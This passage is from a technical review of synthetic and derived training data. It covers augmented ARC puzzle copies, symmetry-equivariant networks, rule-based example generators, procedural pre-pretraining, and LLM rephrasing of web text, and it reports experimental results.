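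With 300 copies per puzzle the model did almost as well as with 1,000, and with 30 it came within 4% of the maximum. Thirty copies are about a thousandth of one percent of all possible views. This pattern is close to what the variance formula suggests, though variance is not the same as the share of puzzles solved. The developers also used the copies after training. The model answered every view of a test puzzle, a program converted the answers back to the original view, and the most common one became the final answer. ARC Prize found that the copies mattered more in training than in this vote.

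HRM also avoids the contradiction in the table of views. It receives one input grid at a time, with a code that identifies both the puzzle and the transformation. A rotated copy has its own code, so the model can learn "fills its row" for one code and "fills its column" for another. It learns what each code means from each puzzle's worked examples, including those of the test puzzles. When Schürholt trained it on the 400 evaluation puzzles alone, without the 560 others its developers had added, it still reached 31%. Much of the score therefore came from the worked examples of the evaluation puzzles and their copies.

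ARC Prize did not determine whether the rotations or the colour swaps helped more. Developers have largely kept the original method anyway. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 copies of each puzzle and also shifts the grids at random within a 30×30 frame.

### When a model's answers differ between views

Majority voting is useful only because a model does not always give equivalent answers to different views of the same puzzle. These differences are direct evidence for the first premise, that ordinary training leaves learnable structure unlearned, since the correct solutions are the same up to a rotation or a colour swap.

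Franzen and colleagues use these differences more fully than a vote does. Their language model gives each candidate answer a probability under every view, and they multiply each answer's probabilities together. Suppose the right answer is A, and that one view gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, while another gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The most probable answer under each view is wrong, but the products are 0.16 for A and 0.05 for each of the others, so combining the views gives the right answer.

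Franzen and colleagues prove that, on average, the combination does at least as well as a randomly chosen view. The combination's error, measured as the divergence from the true probabilities, is the average error of the separate views plus a term that is zero when the views all agree and negative otherwise. In the example, the average loss is 0.92 and the combined loss is 0.75. A model that had fully learned the symmetry would gain nothing from the procedure. Their system solved 71.6% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles for about two cents each, although it had also trained on newly generated instances of the training puzzles.

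### Building the symmetry into the network

A designer can build a network that cannot treat colours differently, instead of teaching it that they are interchangeable. Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* with a design called SE-RRM. It belongs to the same family as HRM and its smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, describe TRM as keeping HRM's repeated refinement of an answer but using a single small network.

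HRM and TRM turn each cell into one vector that depends on its colour. SE-RRM gives each cell a separate slot for every colour. It puts the same learned vector into the slot of whichever colour is present and leaves the other slots at zero. The network then compares slots across cells and across colours, using operations that take no account of the order of the colours. Swapping red and green in the input therefore swaps them in the output, whatever values the parameters have. This property is called equivariance, and for a network f and a colour permutation π it means

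f(π(X)) = π(f(X))

With the colours taken care of, Freinschlag and colleagues needed only the eight rotations and reflections. They compare their results with the published scores of the two older models:

| Model | Parameters | Copies per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 1,000 | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 1,000 | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| SE-RRM | 2 million | 8 | 45.3% | 7.1% |

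SE-RRM and TRM are effectively tied. On ARC-AGI-1, the 95% confidence intervals run from 40.4% to 50.2% for SE-RRM and from 39.7% to 49.4% for TRM, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2 they overlap just as much. SE-RRM reached this result with 125 times fewer copies, but its slot for every colour multiplies the computation and memory by roughly the number of colours, which its smaller network only partly offsets.

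It is harder to tell how much of SE-RRM's score comes from the symmetry. When Freinschlag and colleagues gave TRM all of SE-RRM's settings but not its colour symmetry, TRM's score fell to 32.3%, 13 points below SE-RRM. The benefit of the symmetry is probably smaller than that gap, because changing only TRM's method for deciding when to stop refining an answer lowered its score by almost ten points. The researchers suspect that TRM's settings were tuned for the original method. Some of SE-RRM's advantage must also come from other parts of its design, because it did slightly better than TRM on mazes, 88.8% to 85.3%, with the symmetry switched off. The researchers switched it off because a maze's walls and starting point are not interchangeable.

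The effect of the symmetry is clearer in Sudoku. Freinschlag and colleagues trained all three models on 1,000 9×9 puzzles, plus altered copies, and tested them on 4×4 puzzles. SE-RRM solved 95% of these, while HRM and TRM solved none. However, neither of the older models had trained on many copies with the digits swapped, so more of those copies might have helped. On 16×16 puzzles, SE-RRM filled in about half of the empty cells correctly but did not complete any puzzles.

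### Where the added information comes from

HRM, TRM and SE-RRM used the same original puzzles, but HRM and TRM learned that colours are interchangeable from a thousand copies of each puzzle, while SE-RRM had that symmetry built into its design. In both cases a person supplied this fact, either through the copies or through the architecture. Franzen and colleagues make a similar point formally, writing that the transformations define part of the prior, which is what the solver assumes about solutions before it sees a puzzle.

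An extreme example from Chen and colleagues shows how much such an assumption can contribute. An analyst wants to estimate the mean of a normal distribution from a single observation, say 1.7. If the analyst assumes that the distribution is symmetric around zero and adds the mirrored value −1.7, the estimated mean is exactly zero. If the assumption is true, the estimate has no error, a far larger gain than the factor of two that two views might suggest. But the estimate would have been zero whatever the observation was, so all the information came from the assumption.

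The third premise of the case for derived data was that developers can make useful variations without knowledge that the corpus lacks. Strictly speaking, the usual way of making these copies violates this premise. But it requires little outside knowledge, because a single sentence about colours covers every puzzle, however large the collection.

A program might also find some symmetries itself by trying transformations and keeping those that improve results on held-out puzzles. Chen and colleagues mention several systems that learn which transformations to use. One of them chooses from a set of transformations already known to be valid, so people still supply the candidates.

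### Puzzles in which things fall

If a puzzle's rule is that every coloured cell drops to the bottom of the grid, a clockwise quarter-turn makes the cells slide to the left edge. A program can turn the whole puzzle and give the copy its own code, as in HRM, which produces a consistent puzzle about sliding left. But if the program adds the turned pairs to the original ones as further examples of the same rule, they are wrong, and a solver that has correctly worked out "drop to the bottom" will fail on them.

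Separate codes do not remove the problem entirely. The variance argument requires turned puzzles to be as common as upright ones, and people who invent puzzles probably make things fall more often than slide sideways. This difference matters when the examples don't fully determine the rule. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a real puzzle in which the examples show water flowing downward, but one of the test grids has walls in the way and none of the examples do. Someone who recognises the water can make a good guess about what happens at a wall, but the resemblance is much harder to see when the puzzle is on its side.

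If a symmetry is only approximately true, copies reduce the variance but introduce a bias, and the bias does not shrink as the data grow. Suppose the light in the portraits always comes from the left, so that the left cheek really is brighter than the average of the two by an amount δ. With n portraits and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error for the left cheek is

σ²/n without mirrored copies, and σ²/(2n) + δ² with them

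The copies help only while n is below σ²/(2δ²). If δ is a tenth of σ, the limit is 50 portraits, and with more than that the mirrored copies make the estimate worse. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off and conclude that augmentation may not always help when a symmetry is inexact. A false symmetry is therefore most tempting when data are scarce, because it may well improve the results at first.

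Colours are not always interchangeable either, because in some puzzles a particular colour has a fixed meaning. Freinschlag and colleagues designed SE-RRM so that it starts out treating all colours alike but can learn to tell them apart in puzzles where the difference matters.

Johan Land, an independent researcher, considered using transformed copies to test the programs that models wrote for an ARC-AGI-2 solver, but decided against it. A program that happened to fit the three or four original examples might fail on a rotated or recoloured one. The solver collects up to 29 candidate answers from three commercial models, which work from text, images or code, and one of those models then judges them. In February 2026 the solver had the highest verified score on the benchmark, 72.9%, against 54.2% for the best single model.

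Land's first objection was that recoloured examples add little, because a program that overfits the originals will usually pass the recoloured versions too. This is consistent with the 21.5-bit calculation. The copies contain no more information about the rule, so they can only catch a program that treats colours differently when it should not. HRM began with no knowledge of colours and had to learn to avoid this mistake, whereas a large language model writing code may not need to. Land's second objection was that rotations and reflections break puzzles that depend on orientation, such as those with gravity or those in which the solver has to piece together a map. This is a serious fault in test cases, because a single wrong one can lead the solver to reject a correct program. Land reports no scores with and without the copies, so these objections are a developer's reasoning rather than measured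 results. They do not conflict with HRM's gains from using copies as training data.

The third objection applies to both test cases and training data. A really informative example would have a new input, not a rotated or recoloured version of an old one, and the correct output. Land points out that to produce that output, one must already know the rule, which is what the solver is trying to find.

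## New examples generated from a known rule

Land's third objection does not apply to a puzzle that somebody has already solved. Anyone who knows the rule can write it as a program that generates new inputs and computes the correct output for each. These grids are new, unlike rotated or recoloured copies of grids that somebody drew.

The difference matters because a few examples are rarely enough to identify a rule. In the made-up puzzle from the previous section, a red cell in the top left corner becomes a red top row. "The coloured cell fills its row" explains this, but so does "the top row takes the cell's colour". Rotating, reflecting or recolouring the example can't show which rule is right. After a clockwise quarter-turn, the rules become "the cell fills its column" and "the right-hand column takes the cell's colour", and both still fit. A single new instance with the red cell in the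 middle of the grid is enough to tell them apart, because only the first rule turns the middle row red.

The new pair therefore contains information about the rule that the original pair lacked. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because whoever wrote the program used their knowledge of the correct rule as well as the original pair.

### Re-ARC and its hand-written generators

According to *ARC-GEN* (2025), people spent several months making ARC's examples by hand, usually three to five per puzzle. Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, wrote a generator for each of the 400 training puzzles. Each generator in this collection, called Re-ARC, can produce at least 10,000 different examples, and the median one has only 40 lines of code.

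A generator picks the grid size and the number, shapes, colours and positions of the objects, mostly at random and independently of one another, and builds the matching output. A separate program for each puzzle, the verifier, computes the output from the input alone. Hodel keeps only the pairs for which both programs produce the same output, which still leaves about 1,000 usable examples per second for the median puzzle.

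The hard part is deciding what may vary. If every grid in a puzzle is ten cells wide, the width may be part of the rule or a coincidence. Hodel dropped such restrictions where the rule did not seem to need them. Hodel wanted most people who had seen only the original examples to be able to solve any generated one within three guesses, but does not guarantee this and concedes that a puzzle's true rule is not well defined.

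### Re-ARC2 and its coding agent

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training puzzles, of which Re-ARC already covers 391. For the other 609, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago had a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, write the generators and verifiers. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* describes the process. The agent studied the official examples, wrote both programs and revised them until the verifier reproduced every official pair and the generator had produced 1,000 different pairs that passed. (A few puzzles may not have that many possible examples, so the researchers allowed a lower limit.)

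These automatic checks can miss a rule that the agent has misread in a way that fits the official examples, because it can write the same mistake into both programs, which will then agree. The researchers therefore inspected samples by eye and had the agent correct 19 puzzles, though it had got the rule wrong in only two of them. Then Claude Opus 5, a model from a rival company, worked out each rule independently and flagged 22 of the 609 puzzles. On review, seven had real faults in the generated data, nine reflected errors in ARC's own examples, and six were false alarms.

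The same audit flagged 27 of the 400 puzzles in the hand-written Re-ARC, or 6.8%, compared with 3.6% for Re-ARC2. I would not conclude that the agent writes better generators than a person, because the researchers had already corrected Re-ARC2 once by then, and the Re-ARC figure counts flags rather than confirmed faults.

### What the generated examples added

The researchers then measured how much these examples help a model that already trains on up to 1,000 rotated and recoloured views of each official puzzle. Like HRM, their model looks up a learned code for each view. The standard lookup table stores every code separately. On ARC-AGI-1 this takes about 450 million parameters, over 30 times as many as the network that does the reasoning. An improved memory builds most of each code from shared parts for the puzzle, the orientation and the colour swap, and needs about a fifteenth as many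 parameters as the standard table.

| Benchmark | Task memory | Without generated examples | With generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Standard | 59.97% | 78.50% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Improved | 62.67% | 80.71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Standard | 15.42% | 28.23% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Improved | 18.61% | 37.22% |

Each figure is an average of three or four runs. A slightly different version of the improved memory went from 64.91% to 80.00% on ARC-AGI-1.

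The generated examples raised scores by about 18 points in three of the four comparisons and 13 in the other, while the improved memory added between 2 and 9. The number of training steps was the same with and without the examples, so extra computing does not explain the gain. The generators cover only the training puzzles, so the models did not see solutions to the test puzzles, and practice on one set of rules made them better at learning others.

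Adding rules seems to help more than adding views of the same puzzles. With only the original Re-ARC generators, which cover about two fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles, the improved memory scored 28.47% on that benchmark, achieving roughly half of the full gain. Increasing the rotated and recoloured views of each generated puzzle from 10 to 100 raised the score only from 35.97% to 37.22%. This difference could easily be chance, because the lower figure comes from a single run and repeated runs at the higher setting varied by about 1.8 points. On ARC-AGI-1, the same increase raised the score by 2.9 points with one training algorithm and lowered it by 1.0 with another, again in single runs. All of these tests used 1,000 new instances per puzzle, so they don't show the effect of using 10,000.

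Including exact copies of the evaluation puzzles' worked examples twice per epoch made almost no difference to accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, but including them 100 times cut it from 79.25% to 55.38%. The copies also displaced generated examples, so memorisation may not be the only cause of the drop.

### Remixing solutions into new rules

Re-ARC and Re-ARC2 produce new instances of existing rules. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, had already tried to generate new rules as well. They wrote 100 programs by hand, called seeds, each containing an English description of an ARC training puzzle, a function that solves it and a function that makes new inputs. A language model altered and combined the descriptions, then wrote code for each new description using similar seeds as a guide. Running the code produced the grids, so the answers always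 followed the rule in the program.

Li and colleagues later added 60 seeds for puzzles that were still hard for their models, and made 200,000 problems from all 160 seeds. Their largest training set had 400,000 problems, including earlier batches and 100,000 examples from Re-ARC. They trained two models on it, one to write a program for the rule and the other to predict the output grid directly. With some further training on each test puzzle, the two models together solved 56.75% of the public evaluation set, close to the average person's 60.2%.

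Accuracy kept rising as Li and colleagues generated more problems, but it soon levelled off as they wrote more seeds. They suspect that each seed introduces a few basic concepts, and that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones. If so, developers could keep improving a model with computing alone once they had written enough seeds. The Re-ARC2 results suggest that computing alone may not be enough, since adding generators for 609 more puzzles raised scores on ARC-AGI-2 by almost nine points. The two findings may be compatible, because a language model that remixes seeds can add concepts the seeds lack, whereas Re-ARC2 offers practice only on the rules it contains.

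The language model contributed to the result. With 100,000 problems in both cases, the combined accuracy of the two trained models was 19.5% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and 26.5% when the larger GPT-4 wrote them.

### Who solved the puzzle?

A person wrote the code that generates Re-ARC's examples, and GPT-5.4, which had learned from a vast amount of other text, usually wrote it for Re-ARC2. Part of the gain may therefore come from human or model understanding that the code passes on through the examples. By the Kolmogorov bound, the examples can contain little more information than the code and the random choices used to generate them.

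*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* concedes that a comparison with and without Re-ARC is not strictly like for like, but argues that the generators add no assumptions beyond the scope of the training puzzles. That is hard to reconcile with how Hodel wrote them, because three to five examples do not determine which of their features are accidental, and he had to decide that himself.

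Li and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that "the true training data is 160 seeds" and that the hundreds of thousands of problems come from computing on those seeds. By that count, the method uses little data but a lot of computing. I think this is a good reply, because having a rule in writing is not the same as being able to apply it. A program for addition takes a few lines, but a network needs a great many sums before it adds reliably, and one correct program can generate them all. The gains on puzzles that no generator covers also suggest that the model learned more than a list of solutions.

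So the reply supports the second premise, that varied examples teach more than repeats do, but not the third, that developers can make those examples without knowledge that the corpus lacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a more compelling system would discover for itself the knowledge they put into the seeds. To test the third premise, a model that had learned only from the puzzles would have to write the generators.

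### Abstract rules before language

Researchers can also invent rules unrelated to any corpus and use them to generate training data without anyone having to solve a problem. In pre-pretraining, a language model trains on this kind of data before it trains on text. Researchers hope the model will pick up general skills, such as keeping track of what came earlier, before it learns any words.

Balanced brackets are a common choice: long strings with many types of bracket, in which every opening bracket eventually has a matching closing one. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that training a small model on brackets raised its accuracy from 10% to 98% at retrieving one item from a list. For the various skills they tested, shuffling the symbols within the best training sequences removed the benefit, so the structure was essential. With a little rule-made data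 of various kinds, larger models reached the same loss using only 55% as much web text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematics.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used sequences of grids, each 12 by 12 cells in ten colours. A small neural network with random weights determines each cell's next colour from the cells around it. Every sequence has a different network, so a model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids rather than memorise it. The researchers discarded sequences that the compression program gzip could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too predictable. Models trained first on 164 million tokens of this data later reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) up to 6% lower on ordinary text, and 8.6% lower in the best case. They also beat models whose first phase used 1.6 billion tokens of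 real text.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026) offers a more mundane explanation. It repeated one of the automata experiments and got a 5.4% improvement. Changing only the spread of the random numbers from which the model's word representations start improved the model that had never seen an automaton by 9.0%, and the automata then no longer made a difference. The paper also found that earlier comparisons had put real text at a disadvantage in the first phase by restarting the optimiser, the software that adjusts the parameters, between the two phases.

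The next experiment added data generated from rules to a fixed amount of text, with the best starting values chosen for each method. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, adding either bracket or automaton data lowered the loss of a 336-million-parameter model, but the advantage was gone with a billion tokens.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. A model with 3 billion parameters that was first trained on brackets averaged 62.3 on a set of benchmarks after 63 billion tokens of text, while an ordinary model averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. In shorter runs, training first on automata added 1.2 points on average. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the gains to practice at finding a specific earlier item, because grammar scores did not improve consistently. The choice of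 task matters a great deal. Practice at removing duplicates from a list lowered the average by 7.2 points, although Jiang and colleagues had found the same task useful in smaller models. These results carry less weight than the scale suggests, since most settings were run only once and the researchers did not vary the starting values. They also measured benchmark scores rather than loss, so the gains may be real even if the model is no better at predicting text.

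Training on rule-made data also takes computing that could be used to train on text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* found that when the total computing was fixed, including rule-made data never lowered the loss on text. With plentiful text and 10^18 operations, training on text alone gave a loss of 0.9794 bits per byte. Using 1% of the operations for automata raised the loss to 0.9803, and using 5% raised it to 0.9830. A model with 881 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens did not benefit either. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating them was a better use of the computing than training on brackets or automata.

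One reason may be that the models forgot what they had practised. Their performance on the rule-made data began to get worse as soon as they started training on text. Mixing the same data into every batch prevented this but did not reliably make the models better at predicting text.

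## Rewriting text in other words and forms

A program can generate endless sums from the rules of addition, but no exact rule produces news reports or product pages, so developers ask a language model to restate existing ones. Pratyush Maini and colleagues set out the method in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), and by 2025 it was common practice. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report from the data company DatologyAI, lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among models whose developers report using the method or gaining from it.

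### From a web page to a training mixture

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues describe one typical version of the procedure in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They used the procedure to make FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens.

1. Choose the documents. Most of their experiments used web pages that a classifier had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value.
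2. Prompt a model to restate each document. Their four main prompts ask for a FAQ that runs from basic to advanced questions, a table with a question about it, a step-by-step tutorial, or a mathematical word problem with a worked solution.
3. Filter the results. This step can be light. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, removed only rewrites that were far too short or too long.
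4. Mix the rewrites with original text, often half and half, and train on the mixture.

The prompt determines how much the model may change. Under the prompt in *KItCAT* (2026), the model must rewrite the text in one of nine styles, at about the same length, without adding, altering or dropping any fact. A model asked for a word problem has far more freedom.

Kang and colleagues reproduce a sales page for a Porsche intercooler, which cools the air going into the engine, and two rewrites of the page by the model Mistral-7B. One is a Wikipedia-style article and the other is a list of questions and answers.

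| Original page | Article | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Menu text such as "Home" and "More Views" | Dropped | Dropped |
| 100% more cooling area than the stock unit | Kept | Garbled: given as the cooling area of the stock unit itself |
| "Bolts in stock location" | Clearer: the cooler is designed to bolt into the stock location | Misread: asks where "the bolts" go |
| Silver or black, "(allow 2-weeks)" | Newly explicit: the wait is for delivery of the black finish | Newly explicit: the wait is for the black finish |
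| A larger cooler gives cooler air, which allows more power | Kept as one chain | Split between two questions, the second of which refers only to "this" |
| No recommendation | Adds that the part is "an ideal choice" | Adds none |

A filter that checks only length would pass both versions, errors included. The two weeks may also be a guess, because the original is unclear about whether the wait applies to both colours.

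A mathematical version could state facts that the page only implies. According to the page, the cooling area is also 35% larger than that of any other aftermarket cooler, so the largest rival has 2/1.35, or about 1.48, times the area of the stock unit. Stating this ratio adds no information in Shannon's sense, but a model trained on the rewrite would not have to work it out.

### Reciting a fact without being able to use it

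A model can memorize a sentence and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people. Each person's six-sentence biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small model on all the biographies, then taught it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

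| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

More repetition did not help. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times could reproduce the text almost perfectly but still answered few questions about the second group.

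This is probably because the model can use any earlier text to predict the next word. If every biography of Anya gives her birth date, then her university, then her employer, the model can learn that someone with that birth date and university works at Meta. It never needs to connect Meta with Anya's name, but a question about her employer gives only her name. Shuffling the sentences makes that shortcut unreliable.

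Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by training a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text stated it. With five shuffled rewordings per person, the classifier succeeded almost every time, even before the text had stated any of the six facts.

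This is strong evidence for the second premise, that varied versions teach more than repeats do. The shuffled copies are also unusually pure derived data, since a program can make them without any added information about the people, although the programmer does assume that sentence order doesn't matter. Each person needs several versions. When everyone had a single biography with its sentences in random order, accuracy fell to 4.4%.

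The experiment probably overstates how much rewriting would help a model trained on real web text. When the researchers rewrote the biographies of only some people, the model also became better at answering questions about the others. A web corpus already describes many people in many ways, so a model trained on it may already have learned to attach facts to names. Including questions about half of the people in pretraining also helped, raising accuracy for the rest to 86.6% with only one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li later repeated the work with up to 20 million people and reported similar results.

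### Writing down links between facts

EntiGraph, a method from *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), makes explicit the connections that a document only implies. A language model lists the people, places and concepts in the document, then writes a separate passage about how each pair, and each group of three, are related in it. For example, a book may say in one chapter that Anna employs Boris and in another that Boris betrayed Clara, but never mention Anna and Clara together. The model would write a passage about how Anna and Clara are related.

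Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite 265 articles and short books, which turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. They trained Llama 3 8B, an existing general-purpose model, on the result and tested it with 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the texts, without letting it consult them. Its accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. Training on the unaltered texts instead made the model less accurate than the original. The original model scored 60.35% when a search system found relevant passages for it.

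Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. Yang and colleagues explain the curve with a simplified model. Suppose a source mentions V entities and states any given link between two of them with probability λ/V, where λ is greater than 1. The student memorises only the links it has read. In each round, the rewriter picks two entities at random, and if a chain of stated links leads from the first to the second, it writes down a direct link from the first to everything along the chain. The share of links that the student knows then rises towards

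λ/V + (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

With 1,000 entities and λ = 2, the source contains 0.2% of all possible links, but a rewriter could eventually derive about 64%. The number of derived links grows steadily at first, then slows and finally stops. More computation can recover links that the source implies, but no amount of rewriting can produce the remaining 36%, because no chain of stated facts leads to them. The calculation probably exaggerates the need for rewriting, since real models can infer some links without it.

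### Repetition and rephrasing in large training runs

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used rephrasing for Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Its researchers wanted to train the model on the best text several times, but rephrased it between passes. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, rephrasing gave better results than repeating the original wording. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) attributes the advantage to reduced overfitting, because a model that has memorised one wording may recite it when a user asks for something slightly different. The biographies suggest the same explanation. Rephrasing should help most with recall of facts, which SimpleQA measures.

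Maini and colleagues had already found that rewriting helps in general pretraining. Their models with 1.3 billion parameters predicted a varied collection of text better after training on 150 billion tokens of web text and its rewrites than after training on twice as many tokens of web text alone.

*BeyondWeb*, a paper from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports larger gains. A model with 8 billion parameters needed only 23.2 billion tokens of the company's mixture to match the benchmark scores of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an ordinary web corpus. Not all of this 7.7-fold speedup is due to rewriting, because the company's rewriter worked from carefully selected pages of a different corpus.

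Its smaller experiments are more useful because they control for the source. The researchers trained models with one billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of good web text and another 10 billion tokens that varied between models.

| Second half of the training data | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same text again | 45.5% |
| Further real text | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the text | 46.7% |
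| Rephrased versions of the text | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb's own mixture of rewrites | 50.4% |

Rephrasing beat repetition by 3.7 points, while adding 10 billion tokens of real text beat repetition by only 0.7. DatologyAI concludes that well-designed synthetic data can get past the "data wall", the point at which good human text runs out. A more cautious reading is that these benchmarks barely measure the value of more text at this scale, and may mostly measure how used a model is to clear, instructive writing.

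### How much rewritten text to use

Kang and colleagues measured loss on human-written text instead, which avoids that problem. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens, mixing web pages with rewrites in different proportions. Rewrites alone were no better than web pages alone. But with large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained only on web pages.

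The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%. For text rewritten as questions and answers, it was nearer 50% in small training runs and fell towards 30% in larger ones. These figures are approximate because the detailed search covered 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

Niklaus and colleagues found that a much higher share of rewrites, between 60% and 80%, worked best, but they measured benchmark scores. Including some original text improved their models' scores, mainly on tests of everyday common sense. Tutorials alone gave an average score of 12.32, compared with 14.30 for tutorials mixed with web pages. A developer who wants good test results may therefore choose a larger share of rewrites than one who wants a model to predict human writing.

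Kang and colleagues got different results with text written from scratch. They had Mistral-7B outline a textbook from a web page, then write each chapter from the outline alone. Training only on these textbooks gave a notably higher loss than training on web pages. In models with one billion parameters, a mixture with one third textbooks began to give a lower loss than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds never did. In small runs, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

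The outline probably explains much of the difference. A rephrased page keeps most of the original's details, but an outline drops nearly all of them, so the model has to fill in the chapters from memory. The outlines can also be wrong. One sample, about the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, lists the Gulf Coast League, a baseball league, as one of the team's training fields.

### Joining rewrites into megadocs

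Developers usually shuffle all their rewrites together, so a model may see two versions of a document thousands of training steps apart. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) instead joined all the rewrites of each document, followed by the original, into one "megadoc". They started with 164,000 web documents, about 200 million tokens, and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each one up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia.

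The researchers trained models with 300 million parameters and measured their loss on ordinary web text. The best model trained on the originals alone, with as much repetition as was useful, reached 3.55. Adding 32 shuffled rewrites per document lowered this to 3.41. To express the gain in data, Kim and colleagues used a scaling law from their earlier work, in which loss falls towards 1.89 with an exponent of 0.23:

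data efficiency = [(3.55 − 1.89) / (3.41 − 1.89)]^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47

The paper's own figure, calculated from unrounded losses, is 1.48, which means a developer without rewrites would need 48% more human text to get the same improvement. Joining the same rewrites into megadocs raised the figure to 1.64.

A different kind of megadoc reached 1.80. To make it, the rewriter splits the original into pieces and inserts a passage before each new piece, explaining how that piece follows from the earlier text. The rewriter is prompted to supply missing background knowledge, so more of this gain may come from what it already knew. The result for the joined rewrites is easier to interpret because they contain the same sentences as the shuffled ones.

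Part of the benefit of megadocs comes from longer training. With megadocs, the models could go through the originals 32 times before overfitting, compared with 16 times for shuffled rewrites. When both methods used the settings that suited shuffled rewrites, megadocs kept a small advantage, but it no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

Placing the original last worked slightly better than placing it first. Kim and colleagues connect this with the chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues, in which models learned more from the harder direction of prediction. The rewrites average 708 tokens and the originals 1,243, so a model that reads the rewrites first has to predict details in the original that the rewrites left out.

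Rewrites also helped when combined with the better training methods from Kim and colleagues' earlier study, such as averaging several models. With rewrites, the loss was at least 0.12 lower than the estimated limit for averaging ever more models trained on the originals.

### Wording, format or links

Rewriting could help by varying the wording, putting the text into a cleaner or more useful format, or stating links that were only implicit. Most rewrites do all of these at once, and few experiments separate their effects.

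The biographies give the clearest evidence that variety itself helps, because shuffling sentences neither cleans the text nor states new links. Niklaus and colleagues found signs of the same effect in web text when they compared two rewriters of similar size. Given the prompt for mathematical problems, Qwen 3 followed the required format in all 1,000 sampled outputs, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites did better, averaging 16.55 across the four formats against 14.49 for Qwen's. In a larger sample, 76% of Qwen's rewrites began with "Problem:". The researchers conclude that variety matters more than tidy formatting. The comparison isn't conclusive, because SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks.

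Format clearly affects benchmark scores. Niklaus and colleagues kept the rewriter, source pages and amount of training fixed and changed only the prompt:

| Training text | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Source pages only | 11.82 |
| Half Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Half tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half FAQs | 14.45 |
| Half tables | 14.83 |
| Half mathematical problems | 15.31 |

Paraphrasing accounts for 1.3 points of improvement and the mathematical format for another 2.2. Repeated runs varied by up to half a point, so the order of the middle three is unreliable.

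Some of this gain comes from the rewrites' resemblance to the tests. In a separate comparison with DCLM, a strong web corpus, the table format raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points but lowered it on a test of predicting how everyday situations continue. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish better training data from data that only resembles the benchmark, and results from Roberts and colleagues on held-out text support that distinction. Models whose only rewrites were FAQs predicted this text worse than models trained with the other three styles, by an average of 0.0226 bits per byte and in all ten mixtures tested. Tables did slightly better than the other styles in all ten, although 59% of the lines in those rewrites are table rows, compared with about 1% in the originals. Each result comes from a single run, but a format can evidently help a model answer questions and still prepare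 it poorly to predict ordinary prose.

Matching the format of the tests can't fully explain why rewriting helps, however. *BeyondWeb* tried adding more real conversations, such as customer support and question-and-answer forums, and found only modest gains that soon levelled off. In the megadoc experiments, models became better at predicting ordinary web pages after training on text in the style of Wikipedia. Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies and found that raw web text was closer to their test sets than the rewrites were.

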